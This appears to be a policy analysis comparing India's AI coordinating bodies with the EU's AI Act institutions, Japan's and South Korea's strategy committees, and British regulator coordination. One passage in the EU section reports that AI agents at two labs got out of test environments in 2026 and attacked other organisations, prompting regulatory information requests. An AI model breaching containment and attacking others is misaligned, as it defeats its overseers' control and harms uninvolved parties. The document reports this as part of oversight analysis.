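There is no public sign that the AIGEG has met in the nearly eight months since MeitY created it. The ministry does not appear to have announced a decision, a roadmap, a labour assessment or the classification of any AI use as "deploy", "pilot" or "defer". MeitY's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, a notice on the Digital India website, describes the group in one sentence as India's "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI policy, and does not report on its work.

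Parliament has not filled the gap either. Nadkarni reviewed the government's answers on AI during the session that began on 20 July, which covered subjects such as the IndiaAI Mission's safety projects, language models and supply of computing power. Her review includes no answer about the AIGEG, though a member may have asked a question that attracted no notice. In one exchange, Manish Tewari, an opposition member, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries under the Information Technology Act. Prasada, the group's vice-chair, replied that it depended on the service and what the AI system did. Studying such gaps in the law is one of the AIGEG's tasks.

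The group may have met privately. Senior officials also talk to each other often, so ministries may be coordinating even if there are few formal meetings. But if the group has met, it could have disclosed that. The finance ministry usually issues a press release when the Financial Stability and Development Council meets, even though that council discusses matters that can move markets.

After the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, ministries sent in about 762 suggestions for where and how to use AI, Krishnan said in July. The AIGEG could have sorted these. Even a rough review of the 50 most expensive ideas would have shown companies what the government was likely to buy, and ministries which legal problems kept recurring.

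### The planned AI law

The most important AI policy since April has been the plan for a new law. In December 2025 Prasada had said India did not need one. By late April, officials were telling Aryan that the AIGEG was expected to push for a "unified legal framework" covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including foreign ones. One official argued that rules written for internet companies did not fit AI. The plan also included regulatory sandboxes, which normally let a company test a product in a controlled trial under a regulator's supervision.

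Vaishnaw announced the change of direction on 11 June, when he told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that the country needed a new AI-specific law because AI had greatly changed the world since parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. Nadkarni wondered whether he meant a separate act or part of the long-planned overhaul of the existing one. The difference could matter because an overhaul would most naturally cover online platforms, whereas a separate act could more easily include, say, a hospital that runs a diagnostic model on its own computers.

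Krishnan was more cautious at first. On 3 July he said new rules under existing laws had been enough for the early problems and discussion of further legislation had begun, but he gave no timetable (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Six days later he said the government would talk to interested groups and begin drafting.

By October the plan had become a consultation paper, which Vaishnaw promised on 8 October with a one-month deadline. The New Indian Express reported that it would cover cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills as well as safety and deepfakes. Vaishnaw also said that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed "a techno-legal solution", with industry taking the primary responsibility. The PSA lost the chair of the coordinating group, but the minister evidently still supports the approach in the white paper from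 the PSA's office.

On 23 October, Vaishnaw postponed the consultation paper to the "coming weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). It had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times reported that the ministry blamed advances in AI models for the delay.

That explanation is only partly convincing. If new models can attack software in ways that officials did not foresee in October, the chapter on cybersecurity may well need rewriting. The parts on deepfakes and skills are less urgent to reconsider, and MeitY could have published them first. A consultation paper is meant to ask questions, so it does not have to be right about every new model, and waiting for AI to stop changing would delay publication indefinitely.

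#### The group's part in the law

The only evidence of a role for the AIGEG comes from unnamed officials, who told Aryan in April what they expected the group to do. Reports of the later steps describe Vaishnaw and Krishnan acting on behalf of MeitY. On 8 October Vaishnaw said he would ask "the department" to write the paper and did not mention the AIGEG, which he chairs.

As the group's chair and convener, Vaishnaw and Krishnan could have raised the law with the other members at any time without anyone outside knowing. Whether they act for the ministry or the group may make little practical difference to them, but it matters to everyone else because of what the other members could contribute. The finance ministry could explain how a new law would fit with the rules that banks already follow, and the Chief Economic Adviser could estimate its effect on employment, which is now among the paper's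 subjects.

These ministries will be able to comment in any case before MeitY takes a bill to cabinet, but by then the main choices will be difficult to reopen. The most important is who enforces the law. MeitY could create a new AI regulator, take on the job itself or leave it to the sectoral regulators, and it has an interest in which option is chosen. A coordinating body would be most useful before MeitY settles on one of these options in the consultation paper, and the delay has given the AIGEG more time to discuss them.

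Companies are unlikely to face new duties soon. The main duties of the data protection act will take effect four and a half years after the government published the draft bill in November 2022. At that pace, an AI bill published in early 2027 would start to bind companies in mid-2031. The government could move much faster with a short law on a few serious risks. Meanwhile, MeitY can keep amending the rules under the Information Technology Act, and the Reserve Bank and other regulators can keep writing their own.

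## The European Union: coordination and expert advice set by law

MeitY created India's coordinating group and expert committee with short memoranda, and could change either by issuing a new memorandum. The European Union wrote its equivalents into a statute, the AI Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents.

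Member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, share enforcement. Under Article 70, each of the 27 member states names authorities to supervise AI systems on its territory. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A company that sells a hiring tool in ten member states may therefore deal with ten national authorities, while the developer of the tool's underlying general-purpose model answers to the Commission.

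### The four bodies

| Body | Who sits on it | Who appoints them | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (Article 64) | Commission staff | The Commission | Investigate developers of general-purpose models; run the secretariats of the Board and, jointly, the panel |
| European AI Board (Articles 65 and 66) | One representative of each member state | Each member state | Coordinate national authorities; issue opinions and recommendations |
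| Advisory forum (Article 67) | People from industry, civil society and universities, plus EU agencies and standards bodies | The Commission | Advise the Board and the Commission |
| Scientific panel (Article 68) | Up to 60 independent experts | The Commission | Advise the AI Office and national authorities; send the AI Office formal alerts |

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act had passed, and the Act then gave it duties. Since 2 August 2026 the office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The office is short of staff for this work, and its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the powers began (Stan,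 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Like the proposed AIGG, the Board can advise national authorities but cannot give them orders. One of its subgroups worked with the EU's medical device experts on a set of answers about how the AI Act and the medical device rules apply together. The European Commission lists this document among those the Board has endorsed. A company that makes software for reading X-rays has to follow both sets of rules, so it benefits from a single answer. India's financial regulators could benefit from something similar on bias testing and data protection.

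The Commission can settle disagreements between national authorities about a particular product. Suppose Spain's authority ordered a company to withdraw a hiring tool and Sweden's objected in time. Under Article 81, the Commission would consult Spain and the company and decide whether the order was justified. If it was, the other member states would also have to restrict the tool. If not, Spain would have to lift its order. The proposals for the AIGG gave no body the power to settle such disagreements.

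Interested parties argue their case in the advisory forum. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have a permanent role in it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the forum has 174 members. That is too many to draft an opinion together, so the forum's influence will probably depend on smaller working groups.

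### How the scientific panel can raise an alarm

Article 90 allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. Models in this class are very capable, and their developers have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

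Suppose some of the experts found that a new model could break into hospital networks without help, and that its developer's safety report had missed this. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and the alert would go through these steps:

1. The experts draft the alert, on their own initiative if they wish. They have to identify a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give their reasons.
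2. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all its members, so at least 31 of 60.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks run only from the point at which the alert is complete.
5. If it decides to act, it informs the Board. It can then demand documents from the developer (Article 91), test the model (Article 92), or ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model (Article 93). Three panel members advise the Commission on these measures.
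6. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The AI Office therefore has to make a decision, but it doesn't have to do anything about the hospitals. The regulation also doesn't expressly require the office to explain why it closed an alert. This is strange, because the same regulation requires the office to give reasons when it turns down the panel's request for information about a model, or a national authority's request for the panel's help.

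Panel members also face practical obstacles to issuing alerts. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office has requested, so experts with full-time jobs would have to write their own alerts unpaid, in their spare time. They might also need the developer's internal documents. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise a request for these, and the AI Office must agree that it is necessary and proportionate. Only the member leading the task and two contributors may then see the documents, so the other 57 would have to rely largely on what those colleagues tell them when they vote.

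A high threshold is still reasonable, because news of an alert could badly damage a company and a panel that raised frequent false alarms would soon lose its influence. The panel can also adopt a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object count as agreeing. If it used this for alerts, 31 votes would be much easier to reach.

### What the bodies had done by late 2026

The Board has met ten times since September 2024, most recently on 18 November 2026. Its chair has so far rotated every six months with the presidency of the Council of the EU. At the November meeting, it endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The next meeting, in early March, should be the first under those rules. A year earlier, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating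 leadership model until mid-2026* that governments could not agree on the change.

The forum and the panel are much newer. The Commission appointed their members on 1 June 2026, and the forum first met on 19 June. On 16 November it elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members also discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents. The forum does not appear to have published any advice yet.

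The panel has its full 60 members, most of them academics. The European Commission publishes their names, biographies and declarations of interest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and the members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

The panel soon had its first serious business, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and attacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, and its members contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and the changes the companies had made as a result.

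Stanciuc reported that by 6 December the Commission had received replies and was assessing them. Formal investigations could open that month or in January. They would face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

There is no public sign that the panel has ever issued an alert. One was hardly necessary in this case, because the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves and the Commission was already interested. An alert would be more useful if the AI Office had missed a danger, or had noticed it but wanted to avoid a dispute with a large American company, and the procedure is untested in those conditions. The public might not learn of an alert, because the regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish "opinions or recommendations" and it is unclear whether an alert counts as either.

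Some campaigners doubt that the AI Office can use its powers properly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check. Their concern seems fair, because the evaluation unit has around 36 people and good advice from 60 experts cannot replace staff who can spend months examining one model.

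### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in July 2026. The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the short term, national authorities therefore have less to enforce and the AI Office has more.

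The office's new responsibilities concern AI systems, meaning finished products, as well as the models inside them. It now has exclusive authority over many systems, such as chatbots, whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. Its authority also covers AI built into a very large online platform or search engine, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission already supervises those platforms under another law, so one office can now examine a social network's recommendation system and its AI assistant together.

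This exclusive authority excludes several fields, including law enforcement, border control, the courts, products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI used by financial institutions. The national financial supervisor therefore oversees a European bank's credit-scoring model, much as the Reserve Bank oversees an Indian bank's. The EU has kept part of the sector-by-sector approach that India prefers, even though it has a general AI law.

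The Commission has also drafted rules of procedure for the AI Office's enforcement cases concerning AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, responded to the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

### Legal basis

The comparison between the Board and India's group is seriously limited because the Board coordinates 27 states, each with its own government, parliament and courts, while the AIGEG coordinates ministries of a single government, which already share a cabinet and a prime minister. No one has the same kind of authority over the EU's member states, so they need a treaty or a law to agree who decides what.

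A member state's own arrangements would be a closer match for the AIGEG. In 2025, for example, Ireland decided to spread enforcement of the AI Act over its existing regulators and planned a central office to coordinate them. India has almost exactly the same problem, except that Irish regulators will all be enforcing the same act.

With that caveat, the European experience does not show that a statute speeds things up. The Commission took 22 months from the Act's entry into force to appoint the scientific panel, which left two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. MeitY appointed the TPEC just over five months after the Guidelines recommended it. Changing a statute is also slow. The Omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, which is fast by EU standards.

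The legal basis helps because it requires the bodies to exist and do certain things. Article 67 requires the forum to meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. The Commission could not quietly let the panel lapse because its advice had become inconvenient, whereas MeitY could stop convening the TPEC at any time without breaking any rule. The EU also publishes the Board's agendas and minutes in a public register, so outsiders can at least see that it meets.

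### Independence of the experts

The EU separates experts from interested parties, unlike India, which puts them on the same committee. Members of the EU's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close relatives. Company representatives sit on the advisory forum, where civil society groups can respond to them.

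The TPEC's two professors could probably meet these standards, depending on their outside contracts, but its chair and its three industry representatives could not.

The European panel is more independent of companies than of the Commission. The Commission selects the experts, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, assigns members to tasks and provides the secretariat through the AI Office and its own research service. An expert who wanted a second two-year term might hesitate to embarrass the AI Office. This is partly offset because the panel can start an alert without permission and its opinions are published. The TPEC's memorandum doesn't provide for such alerts or for publishing opinions.

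### A duty to respond

The EU's duty to respond to experts covers only alerts and requests for information. The AI Office must also report regularly to the Board on the requests. For ordinary opinions from the panel or the forum, the Act sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the Commission to explain why it ignored the advice. In India, the AIGEG has no duty to respond to the TPEC on anything.

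MeitY could copy the alert procedure without a new act, because a duty to answer experts would bind only the government. It would have to choose the voting rule carefully, because a majority of the TPEC's six members is four, and the two professors would need support from two other members. If MeitY used the one-third threshold that the EU applies to information requests, the professors could issue an alert on their own. MeitY should also require the AIGEG to give written reasons for taking no action, which the European rules do not require.

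An alert would be less useful to India than to the EU, though. When the AI Office receives one, it can demand the developer's documents and test the model. The AIGEG could only ask the developer to cooperate, or pass the warning to CERT-In or a sectoral regulator, which might not have the power to act on it. A reply within two weeks would still help, because it would at least show the experts which dangers no Indian authority can currently investigate.

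## Japan and South Korea: coordination led by the head of government

Japan and South Korea are closer comparisons for India than the EU is, because each has to coordinate the ministries of a single government. The prime minister chairs Japan's coordinating body and the president chairs South Korea's, whereas India only replaced an adviser with a minister as chair. In both countries, an AI law establishes the body and gives it a part in writing a national plan.

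| | India's AIGEG | Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Office memorandum | AI Promotion Act | AI Basic Act; a regulation until January 2026 |
| Chair | IT minister | Prime minister | President |
| Other members | Junior IT minister and eight officials | All other ministers | Ministers, officials and a majority from outside government |
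| Experts | Separate committee under the MeitY Secretary | Separate panel under a professor | Full members |
| Plan | Ten-year roadmap, with no deadline | Basic plan, now revised every year | Approves the science minister's three-year plan |
| Plans adopted by early December 2026 | None announced | Two | One |

### Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters

The AI Promotion Act became law on 4 June 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. It bans no uses of AI and sets no fines. Most of its articles require the government to support research, train specialists and write guidelines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* links this preference for voluntary measures to the government's philosophy of "agile governance", which holds that fixed rules for a fast-changing technology soon go out of date and may hinder innovation.

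The headquarters is a committee of all the ministers, chaired by the prime minister, according to the English translation of the law, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). It therefore includes the ministers for education, agriculture, foreign affairs, and health and labour, whose Indian counterparts are not on the AIGEG. The two deputies are the chief cabinet secretary, who is the prime minister's main coordinator, and a minister for AI strategy.

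The headquarters' main job is to draft an AI basic plan and see that ministries carry it out. The prime minister takes the draft to the cabinet and must publish it promptly once the cabinet approves it. Since the same ministers sit on both bodies, the cabinet's approval is close to a formality, but it commits the whole government to the plan.

At its first meeting, in September 2025, the headquarters created two working bodies by its own decision: a council of officials from the ministries concerned, and an expert panel chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel, First Meeting: Summary of Proceedings* (2025), 16 members attended the panel's first session. Seven worked for companies such as Sony and the start-up Sakana AI, five were academics and two were lawyers in private practice. The others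 were the director of Japan's AI Safety Institute and the head of an international AI centre in Tokyo.

The panel includes companies, but they hold a smaller share of its seats than industry associations hold on India's TPEC. An academic chairs the panel, and its members include lawyers, which the TPEC lacks. Regulators can attend as observers, as an official from Japan's data protection authority did in April 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel, Fourth Meeting: Summary of Proceedings* (2026). The AIGEG could let Indian regulators observe its meetings too.

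### What the headquarters can ask for

Article 25 lets the headquarters request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may also ask anyone else, including companies, for help if it considers this "particularly necessary". Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures. Under Article 16, the government is to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and then offer guidance and advice.

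None of these articles sets a deadline or a penalty. Suppose an app let people clone a stranger's voice. The headquarters could ask the developer what checks it made, and the government could then advise the developer to require proof of consent. If the developer ignored the advice, it would face no fine under the act, so the government could penalize it only for breaking another law.

Requests probably work much better inside government than with foreign companies, because a Japanese ministry would find it awkward to refuse a body led by the prime minister, while a foreign company has less to lose. Japan's government seems to have noticed the problem, since in July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to review the act and related rules so that officials could evaluate the most capable AI models (Prime Minister's Office, *AI Strategic Headquarters*, 2026). The proposals for India's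 AIGG included no right to request documents at all.

### Two Japanese plans in seven months

The headquarters first met on 12 September 2025 under Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister. The meeting lasted 20 minutes. Ministers described their own AI programmes in turn, and Ishiba ordered work to begin on the plan, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters, First Meeting: Summary of Proceedings* (2025).

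By the third meeting, on 19 December, Takaichi had replaced him. The ministers approved the basic plan and a set of guidelines on the proper use of AI without changing either draft. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters, Third Meeting: Summary of Proceedings* (2025) includes remarks by 15 people, but the meeting lasted only ten minutes, an average of 40 seconds each if all the remarks were spoken aloud. The cabinet adopted the plan four days later.

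Takaichi used the end of that meeting to issue seven instructions, some of them to named ministers. By July it was possible to check several of them:

| Instruction in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give more than 100,000 officials access to Gennai, the government's own AI service, from May | About 180,000 officials covered |
| Build up the AI Safety Institute towards 200 staff, the size of Britain's | Ministries still recruiting; no headcount in the new plan |
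| Host an international AI summit as early as possible | Takaichi asked the AI minister to speed up talks with other countries |
| Expand the basic plan by summer | Done |

The details in the right-hand column come from the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan (Draft)*, the version of the second plan that ministers received. The results are good given that they took only half a year, although giving officials an account on an AI service is much easier than hiring safety researchers, who are scarce.

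The substantive work took place below ministerial level. Five working groups held about 18 meetings in February and March 2026, on subjects such as investment, legal reform and the AI Safety Institute, according to the dates in the Cabinet Office's *Towards the Revision of the AI Basic Plan* (2026). The expert panel then met for two hours in April and again in June. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reports that the headquarters approved the second plan at its fifth meeting, on 10 July, and that the cabinet adopted it on 14 July.

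The schedule left little time for anyone outside government to comment. On 23 June, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business association, complained in its *Opinion on the AI Basic Plan (Draft)* (2026) that it had received less than a week to respond to the draft. It asked for about a month and pointed out that officials had similarly rushed the consultation on the guidelines. India has consulted more widely but more slowly.

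#### Naming a lead ministry

The second plan's most useful feature is that it lists the ministries involved in each task and, where there are several, usually marks one as the lead. The Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's coordinating office, leads the work on cyberattacks that use AI, and 11 other bodies have to help.

The list for voice cloning has seven bodies, including the justice ministry, the patent office and the agency for cultural affairs. Under the Cabinet Office's lead, they are to write guidelines on how existing law protects a person's voice and consider whether Japan needs new legislation. That last question is the hardest, and the plan leaves it open, but a singer whose voice has been copied can see which office is responsible for answering it. A similar list might have brought DPIIT and MeitY together early in India's copyright dispute.

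The plan also covers jobs, one of the AIGEG's main concerns. The Cabinet Office and the health and labour ministry are to study where AI replaces workers and where it assists them, and to base policy on the findings. However, the plan has no equivalent of the AIGEG's "defer" category, and its advice to hesitant organisations is roughly to try AI and learn from the results.

Under the plan, a new AI and digital reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat will coordinate across ministries, and the headquarters will get a stronger secretariat. After ten months of meetings, the government evidently doubted that a committee of ministers was enough.

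### South Korea's presidential committee

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act merged 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unlike the Japanese law, it imposes duties on companies, such as being open about their use of AI and managing risks in "high-impact" fields. The science ministry enforces these duties but has said it will wait a year before imposing fines, as the law firm Cooley notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

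The act divides the work between the ministry and a committee chaired by the president:

- The science minister consults other ministries and local governments and draws up a basic plan every three years.
- The National AI Strategy Committee reviews the plan and has to approve it.
- An AI safety institute evaluates risks. The act gives it a legal basis, and the science minister may operate it.

People from outside government must make up a majority of South Korea's committee, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, whose account describes the act as parliament first passed it. India's drafting committee, by contrast, reserved the AIGG for public bodies. Because the Korean committee includes outsiders, a company executive can help approve a plan that affects the executive's own business. Article 9 of the act addresses this danger by covering the exclusion and recusal of members, whereas the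 TPEC has no such rule.

#### A plan with 99 tasks

South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee began work on 8 September 2025, under President Lee Jae-myung. Within three months it had drafted a plan and held about 100 meetings of its eight subcommittees, six task forces and other groups, as well as an overnight debate. The committee's *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026) also describes a council of vice-ministers who serve as their ministries' chief AI officers. The president's senior secretary for AI chairs it. Most disagreements between ministries probably come up in this council, since its members are senior enough to make concessions and can meet without the president.

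The government discussed the plan in cabinet on 10 February 2026, and the committee approved it on 25 February, at its second full meeting. The plan has 99 tasks for ministries and 326 policy recommendations, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026), and that is a lot for any committee to monitor. The committee has since developed a system for evaluating each ministry's results on AI, which could put real pressure on ministries if the committee publishes the scores.

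#### The data centre fire

Lee also gave the committee a job that had little to do with AI. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries away from the computers. All 709 government systems housed there stopped, and full recovery took 95 days. Two days after the fire began, Lee ordered the committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems. The National AI Strategy Committee approved its proposals in February 2026 and set them out in *AI Government Infrastructure: Directions for Governance and Innovation* (2026).

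The interior ministry is responsible for the centre, and few ministries would want an outside committee to redesign their systems. A president can order this anyway, which India's IT minister could not do. But the order also gave a three-week-old AI committee a large extra task while it was writing its national plan. Presidents are likely to give a committee close to them whatever problem is most urgent at the time.

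#### The vice-chair's vacancy

A president has little time for a committee's daily business, so the committee depends heavily on its full-time vice-chair. In spring 2026 the vice-chair resigned to run for parliament in a June by-election. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, took on the role alongside his own, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), which spells his name differently. A new vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, did not take office until 31 August.

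During the vacancy, the minister who draws up the basic plan was also the second most senior member of the committee that reviews it. MeitY has a similar conflict in India. In South Korea the overlap probably did little harm, because it was a stopgap and the committee had already approved the plan.

Ha promised to "actively coordinate interministerial issues", according to Financial News' *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues* (2026). A week later the committee marked its first anniversary with a long list of achievements. Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026) summarises the list, which includes strategies for manufacturing and humanoid robots, an employment plan and a government-wide group on international AI governance. The list is the committee's own, and in many cases it claims only to have "supported" ministries'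 work, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without the committee.

### Do these bodies settle disputes?

The main argument for having a head of government as chair is that they outrank every minister and so should be able to settle disagreements. The evidence for this is thin. Neither country appears to have published an example of a prime minister or president deciding between two ministries that disagreed about AI. The Japanese minutes of September and December 2025 record no disagreements.

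Ministries may well compromise earlier to avoid arguing in front of the prime minister, an effect that would not appear in any minutes. It is equally possible that officials leave the difficult subjects out. Japan's second plan postpones decisions on liability for losses caused by AI agents, ownership of AI output, and voice cloning. These are hard legal problems, so the delay doesn't prove that ministries are deadlocked.

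The evidence that deadlines help is stronger. Takaichi asked for a new plan by summer and got one in July. Lee's committee produced a draft in three months. The AIGEG, which has no deadlines, has announced no plan. But Japan and South Korea also differ from India in having AI laws, larger secretariats and plans that the law requires, so deadlines alone may not explain the results.

South Korea's experience suggests that a president's backing and working meetings matter more than a statute. The committee wrote its draft plan in the autumn of 2025 with that backing and a hundred working meetings, when its only legal basis was a regulation and the AI Basic Act had not yet taken effect. India could therefore get much of the benefit without waiting for a statute.

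The law may be more useful for helping a body last through changes of government. Japan changed its prime minister and its AI minister within months of the headquarters' first meeting, and the headquarters continued its work. Takaichi's second plan is still organised around the four themes that Ishiba set in September 2025: using AI, creating it, making it trustworthy and working alongside it. By contrast, President Yoon Suk Yeol launched an earlier South Korean committee in September 2024, before the country had an AI law. Parliament impeached him that December, and Lee's government replaced the committee the following September. Parliament wrote the new committee into the AI Basic Act at the end of 2025, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025), but the committee has not yet been through a change of president.

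### The cost in time and attention

Chairing the headquarters takes a Japanese prime minister very little time. The first meeting lasted 20 minutes, and at that length the five meetings held up to July 2026 would have taken an hour and 40 minutes in total. India's prime minister could spare that much time. The inactivity of India's wildlife board shows that a prime minister can neglect a committee, but it doesn't show that such neglect is inevitable.

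Ten minutes is too short to discuss anything, though. The prime minister's presence gives authority to an agreement that officials have already reached, so the work falls to the people who prepare the meeting. Japan has an AI minister who attends the expert panel's sessions, although she is also responsible for economic security, space and several other subjects. South Korea has a full-time vice-chair. The AIGEG's memorandum provides for neither a full-time member nor a secretariat, so if the prime minister took over as chair, there would be no draft to approve.

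A powerful chair can also interfere too much. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the presidential committee should keep control of strategy and of how the government allocates its AI resources, but lose its power to "dictate regulatory changes". The ministries that understand medicine, finance and self-driving cars would write the rules for them. That is sensible for technical rules, because a hospital regulator knows far more about a diagnostic model's mistakes than a committee that also deals with robots and defence. But a committee that could never require a change would have trouble with the cases it exists to handle, such as two ministries giving a hospital incompatible instructions.

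The science ministry seems to have kept the detailed work so far. It drafted the decree that implements the AI Basic Act and reported the draft to the committee on the committee's first day, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

India's independent regulators would have more reason to worry about a committee led by the prime minister. The Reserve Bank can disregard a suggestion from the IT minister's committee, but it would find one from the prime minister's much harder to disregard, even if the suggestion had no more legal force.

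Heads of government also tend to set national goals and then have to defend them. South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Japan plans to declare in its revised national security documents that it aims to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), a Jiji Press report. Such goals help to secure money, and Takaichi has promised more than ¥1 trillion for AI. They could also make it harder for a labour or health minister to argue for delaying a product, though no published record shows this happening in either country. The risk matters for India because its group must decide which uses of AI to defer, and a prime minister who had promised to win the AI race may be reluctant to defer any.

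Dividing the work between Vaishnaw and the prime minister would suit India better than simply giving the AIGEG a more senior chair. Vaishnaw could continue to run the group, with a full-time deputy and a council of senior officials from every ministry that uses AI. Once or twice a year, the prime minister could hold a short meeting to approve a plan that names a lead ministry for each task and to decide any disputes the ministers had not settled. Approving the plan would take no more than 20 minutes, though disputes would take longer.

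## The United Kingdom and the United States: coordination without a general AI law

Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States has a general AI law, though some American states have passed their own. Like India, both countries rely mostly on regulators that existed before AI became a concern. British regulators coordinate through a forum they created by agreement, whereas the American president coordinates the departments under him by issuing executive orders.

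### Shared principles and a central team in Britain

In March 2023 the British government proposed that each regulator apply the same five principles to AI in its own field. SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024), from the Society for Computers and Law, lists them:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- organisations should be suitably open about their AI and able to explain its results
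- AI should treat people fairly
- someone should be answerable for each system
- people should be able to challenge an AI system's decision and have harm put right

The principles have no legal force of their own, so a regulator can enforce them only through powers it already has. They are also broad enough for regulators to interpret differently. Under the fairness principle, the medicines regulator might check whether software that detects skin cancer works on dark skin, while the financial regulator might check whether a lender's model overcharges loyal customers.

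The UK government created a "central function" in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to keep regulators' approaches consistent. According to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's February 2024 response to a public consultation, this included recruiting a multidisciplinary team to assess and monitor AI risks across sectors. The central function was also meant to address gaps in regulation, as India's drafting committee wanted the AIGG to do. The British team cannot give orders to regulators, but it consists of officials hired for the work, whereas the AIGEG has ten senior members and no staff.

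The government also asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, and they did. The AIGEG could copy this easily and at almost no cost. A few pages each from the Reserve Bank, SEBI and the Competition Commission would show where their plans overlap.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Four British regulators also coordinate among themselves, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF):

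- Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety
- the Competition and Markets Authority
- the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law
- the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets

The forum began in July 2020 as a voluntary arrangement. The FCA says it was first an observer and became a full member in April 2021.

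The forum's most relevant project for India was the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service that opened in 2024. A company could ask the hub a question that involved at least two of the four regulators and receive one joint answer. The Indian bank that wants to test its lending model for caste bias needs this kind of answer from the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board. But the hub's advice was informal, so a company could not treat it as a guarantee.

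The regulators then published case studies from the hub so that more companies could use the answers. In September 2025 the forum received £800,000 to build a "one-stop-shop" library of digital regulation, according to DRCF's *News & Events*. A library is cheaper to run than an advice service and helps more companies, but is less useful to a company with an unusual problem.

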